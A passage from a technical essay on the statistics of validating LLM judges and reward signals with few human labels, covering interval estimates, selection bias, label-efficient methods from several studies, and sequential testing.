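Bowyer and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that one system is better than the other. If a new system gets 16 of 20 items right and the old one gets 14 of a different 20 right, the Beta-Bernoulli method gives a 76% probability that the new one is better. The developer can weigh this probability against the possible gain and loss. If adopting a worse system would do six times as much harm as adopting a better one would do good, the switch is worthwhile only above 86%, so 76% is too low.

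A small sample can also miss rare faults. If none of 40 randomly chosen outputs contains a particular fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 7% of outputs, and optimization can make a much rarer fault common. A fault that appears only in bad answers is even harder to exclude. The example has only 8 bad answers, so a fault absent from all of them could still affect up to 31% of bad answers.

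Calibration is also hard to measure with so few labels. To calculate the expected calibration error, a developer might sort 40 predictions into ten groups of four, with stated probabilities from 50% to 95%. Each group's observed frequency can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated signal would show an average error of about 17 percentage points. With 4,000 labels, the figure would be under 2 points. *RewardUQ* reported errors that were typically below 10 points. With 40 labels, a developer couldn't distinguish errors of that size from perfect calibration.

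Scarce labels also make agreement within an ensemble less informative. Reward models built from the same pretrained model start with the same assumptions, and a few labels hardly change them. Suppose, for simplicity, that each member's score is a weighted average of a shared starting guess and its training labels, with the guess given as much weight as 400 labels. The guess is wrong by 1 point, individual labels have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each member trains on its own resample of the labels.

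| Labels | Typical disagreement between members | Remaining shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The ensemble reports the same uncertainty with 40 labels as with 4,000, but its error is ten times as large with 40. In practice the members usually train on the same labels and differ only in their random seeds, so they may disagree even less. The Laplace approximation instead reports high uncertainty until the training comparisons reduce it. These are theoretical expectations. The reward models in *RewardUQ* and in the study by Coste and colleagues learned from tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so neither study shows how well uncertainty estimates work with a few dozen labels.

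### Using the same labels to fit, select and check

A developer with 40 labels may want to use them to write the judge's prompt, choose between several versions and measure the accuracy of the one chosen. Using the same labels for all three will make the measured accuracy too high. If five judge prompts are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, at least one will pass the 20-label gate 74% of the time, compared with 24% for a single prompt.

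In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Avital Oliver and colleagues examined methods for training image classifiers with few labels. They pointed out that researchers often tuned these methods on validation sets much larger than the labelled training set, which nobody with few labels could do. They calculated that measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence could take nearly 20,000 labels.

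Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho found a similar problem with language models in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Researchers had reported that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they had used many more to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful, with methods including cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and tests on it. The chosen prompts were on average only slightly better than random ones, and much worse than those chosen with a large held-out set. In Hu and Tang's more recent loops, the reported score was far too high when selection used 16 items.

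Separate sets of labels prevent this bias but leave fewer labels for each purpose. If a developer uses 20 labels to select and another 20 to check, the gate is as error-prone as any gate with 20 labels, rather than 40. Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, varied the division of labels in a different setting, a simulation of 50 devices, each with its own image classifier and a small set of labelled images. A device can ask its neighbours to classify an image and combine their answers with its own. It needs labels to estimate how far to trust each neighbour, and it can't use those labels for training.

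| Share of labels kept for checking | Accuracy before collaboration | Accuracy after collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 78.4% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| 30% | 76.5% | 85.5% |

As the share of labels kept for checking rose to about 20%, the devices' own classifiers got slightly worse, but the choice of neighbours improved by more. Each row of the table averages three runs, and the difference between 20% and 30% is smaller than the variation between runs. Lanier and colleagues say that in their main experiments the checking labels came from a separate pool and replaced training labels only in the second stage. If they did the same here, the table understates the harm from dividing a fixed set of labels between training and checking.

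The best share of labels to keep for checking is probably different for smaller sets, because a check's precision depends on how many labels it uses. Keeping 20% gave each device about 200 checking labels, while 5% gave it about 50, which Lanier and colleagues consider too few for reliable estimates of trust. A developer with 40 labels who kept 20% would have only 8 for checking, so a smaller set may need a larger share.

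Lanier and colleagues also tested a gate that reduces how much a device learns from its neighbours when they do worse on its checking labels. With about 50 labels, accuracy was 82.5% with the gate and 83.5% without it. They suggest that the gate blocked some useful training because the labelled sample was noisy. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is about one standard deviation over three runs. The paper's tables also give between 82.2% and 83.1% for what appear to be the same settings with the gate on. Lanier and colleagues keep the gate to protect against bad neighbours, but the test couldn't show that benefit because none of the simulated neighbours was malicious.

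The same study shows why a check should fit as little as possible to scarce labels. Accuracy was 81.2% when each neighbour had its own freely adjustable weight, and 86.5% with the main method, which calculates the weights from six summary features, such as a neighbour's accuracy on the checking labels.

### Evidence that 80 labels can be enough

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a small set of labels can be enough. Its method builds an evaluation signal from human feedback such as ratings or a thumbs up. A language model proposes criteria for good outputs, and the method adds existing metrics from a collection of 48. It then uses the feedback to choose and weight about five of these criteria and metrics.

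One experiment tested a method that picks evaluation measures by how well they match a set of labels. It used 5 to 640 labels for chatbot answers and code suggestions, and 5 to 160 for simplified sentences. On all three datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 labels, and with fewer labels, results varied widely from run to run. With 10 or 20 labels on the code suggestions, the method did better when it used only newly written criteria and ignored the 48 existing metrics. A larger collection contains more measures that match a few labels by chance, so the method now leaves out the existing metrics by default when there are fewer than 80 labels.

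However, the signals levelled off at a modest quality. Ryan and colleagues measured this quality with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that the signal and people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, $\tau$ was 0.34 for chatbot answers, 0.32 for simplified sentences and 0.15 for code suggestions. If we ignore ties, the signals ranked 67%, 66% and 57% of pairs in the same order as people did.

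The 80 labels were also only enough to build the signal. The researchers measured its quality on full test sets, and two of the three datasets contain thousands of labelled items. A developer who uses all 80 labels to build a signal has none left to check it. Holding back 40 for the check would tell the developer little, because with 40 labels a useless signal would often show a $\tau$ anywhere between about −0.22 and 0.22.

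For travel plans, the method had 37 labelled training examples. Its signal reached a $\tau$ of 0.37 with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, but −0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. Without checking the signal against separate test labels, a developer using GPT-4o-mini would have had little reason to suspect it was worthless.

Ryan and colleagues also optimized against one of their signals. They took 25 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated airline customers, and recorded eight attempts at each. Instead of human labels, they used an exact check of whether each attempt succeeded. They built a signal from these results and used GEPA to improve the agent's prompt against it. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when GEPA used the exact check itself.

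So a signal built from few labels can be good enough to optimize, at least under these conditions. The labels contained no human error, and GEPA changed only the prompt, which limits how far optimization can push a system towards the signal's faults. The 200 labelled attempts came from 25 tasks, so they were worth fewer than 200 independent labels. The average improvement amounted to three of the 25 test tasks. The researchers warn that metrics built from so few tasks can pick up peculiarities of the data, and the method had already discarded two of the five metrics it chose here because they counted against success.

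### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer may be able to get more from each label by choosing carefully what to label. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, do this to estimate how well an LLM judge's scores correlate with human scores. Their method works as follows:

1. The judge and several other language models score every output.
2. The method calculates the judge's average correlation with the other models over the whole set.
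3. It draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget, and repeats the calculation on each.
4. People label the subset whose result is closest to that of the whole set, and the judge's correlation with those labels is the estimate.

If a subset makes the judge look unusually good or bad compared with other models, it will probably do the same compared with people, so the method avoids it.

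Unell and colleagues tested budgets of 5 to 50 labels with five judges and 15 sets of 300 human-rated items, covering summaries, stories and medical texts. On average, the method reduced the estimate's error by 18.7% compared with random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. With 20 random labels and a true correlation of 0.6, the typical error is about 0.15, so an 18.7% reduction would bring it to about 0.12.

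A developer labels only one subset, so the result of a single trial matters as well as the average. Metric Match was closer to the truth than random selection in about 59% of trials with 5 labels and in about half of trials with 50. Its average error was much lower than you would expect from these rates, so its main benefit may be avoiding the most misleading samples.

The researchers also used the estimates to make pass/fail decisions at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They counted a win for Metric Match when it made the right decision and random selection made the wrong one. It won 57% of the time on average, apparently excluding trials where both methods were right or both were wrong. With 50 labels, it had a clear advantage on only one of the four correlation measures.

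The method depends on other models' scores behaving like human scores. A fault that all the models share won't affect their agreement, so the method may not select the outputs that reveal it. Unell and colleagues note that the method can do worse than random selection when the assumption fails, and that nobody can yet predict the benefit. The method also gives an estimate without a confidence interval. The chosen items aren't a random sample, so a developer can't simply reuse their labels for PPI.

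### Borrowing information from other data

Results from similar tasks can supply a more informative prior. Suppose the developer previously tested the example judge on a similar task, where it accepted 4 of 20 bad answers. Adding those results to the 2 of 8 gives a Beta(7, 23) distribution, which narrows the 95% interval for the false-positive rate from 7–60% to about 10–40%.

This is risky if the tasks differ. If the judge accepts half of the bad answers on the new task, it would typically accept 4 of the 8. With the same prior, the interval would then end at about 47%, below the true rate of 50%. Bowyer and colleagues use an even prior because a more specific one can narrow the interval but may introduce bias. Qiu's correction borrows less, because it takes only the variation between sources from earlier results and leaves the score itself alone.

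A developer can also train a predictor of correctness on tasks that have plenty of labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use such a predictor to choose which of a weak model's answers to train a stronger model on. Their predictor is a small neural network that uses the weak model's internal activations to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. They trained it on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice tests without using any labels from them.

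The predictor ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time, and 98% of the answers it selected were correct. Six of the eight models then trained on selected answers did at least as well as models trained on the true labels, allowing for differences that could be due to chance.

Transfer was less reliable in mathematics. A predictor trained on one set of problems and applied to a harder set ranked answers correctly 83% of the time. Its probabilities had a calibration error of 11 points, and 31% of the selected answers were wrong. Training on the selected answers still gave about 90% of the improvement that true labels gave. Performance also fell when the task format changed, for example between multiple-choice questions and chess puzzles. A developer therefore needs some trusted labels from the new task to check whether the predictor works on it.

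Uzunoğlu and colleagues use such labels to choose how high a predicted probability must be for an answer to qualify. For a threshold $\theta$, they calculate an upper bound on the share of wrong answers among those selected:

$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}$$

Here $n(\theta)$ is the number of labelled answers above the threshold, $\hat r(\theta)$ is the share of them that are wrong, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound $U$ is too low. They pick the lowest threshold for which $U$ is at most 10%. In their test, this selected 16.1% of the answers, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

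The bound isn't much use with very few labels. With $\delta$ at 5%, it takes 150 labelled answers above the threshold to get $U$ down to 10%, even if all of them are correct. If only 16% of answers are above the threshold, the developer has to label more than 900 to get that many. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rates close to 0. An exact binomial bound would need only 29 labelled answers above the threshold, again if all of them are correct.

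The main calculation also doesn't correct for trying several thresholds on the same labels. A standard correction for 20 thresholds would raise the 150 to about 300.

### Labelling in stages and refusing to decide

A developer can decide when to stop labeling as the results come in. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, updates a score after each label and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a 70%-accurate signal from an 85%-accurate one. Each correct verdict from the signal adds $\ln(0.85/0.70) = 0.19$ to the score, and each wrong one adds $\ln(0.15/0.30) = -0.69$. The signal passes if the score reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94, which keeps the chances of passing a 70%-accurate signal and of failing an 85%-accurate one at about 5% each.

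A signal can pass after 16 correct verdicts in a row or fail after 5 wrong ones. On average, the test needs roughly 40 to 50 labels if the true accuracy is 70% or 85%, compared with about 80 for a fixed sample with similar error rates. It needs more labels on average when the accuracy is between those values, and an individual run can take more than 80. The developer has to label outputs in random order and keep the signal unchanged during the test.

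If the labels run out before the gate can decide, it should return neither a pass nor a failure. Some tools give no result below a minimum number of labels. For example, Arawjo's package requires 15 for PPI. A minimum prevents the worst mistakes, but it doesn't make the result precise. A gate that requires 20 labels and 80% agreement exceeds that minimum but still passes a 70%-accurate signal about a quarter of the time.

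A stricter rule passes a signal only if the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval is above 70%. With 20 labels, this requires 19 correct verdicts. A 70%-accurate signal passes less than 1% of the time, but an 85%-accurate one passes only 18% of the time. With 200 labels, the 85%-accurate signal passes almost always. Because small samples mostly lead to refusals under this rule, the developer should record a refusal as a lack of evidence, not as a sign that the signal is poor.
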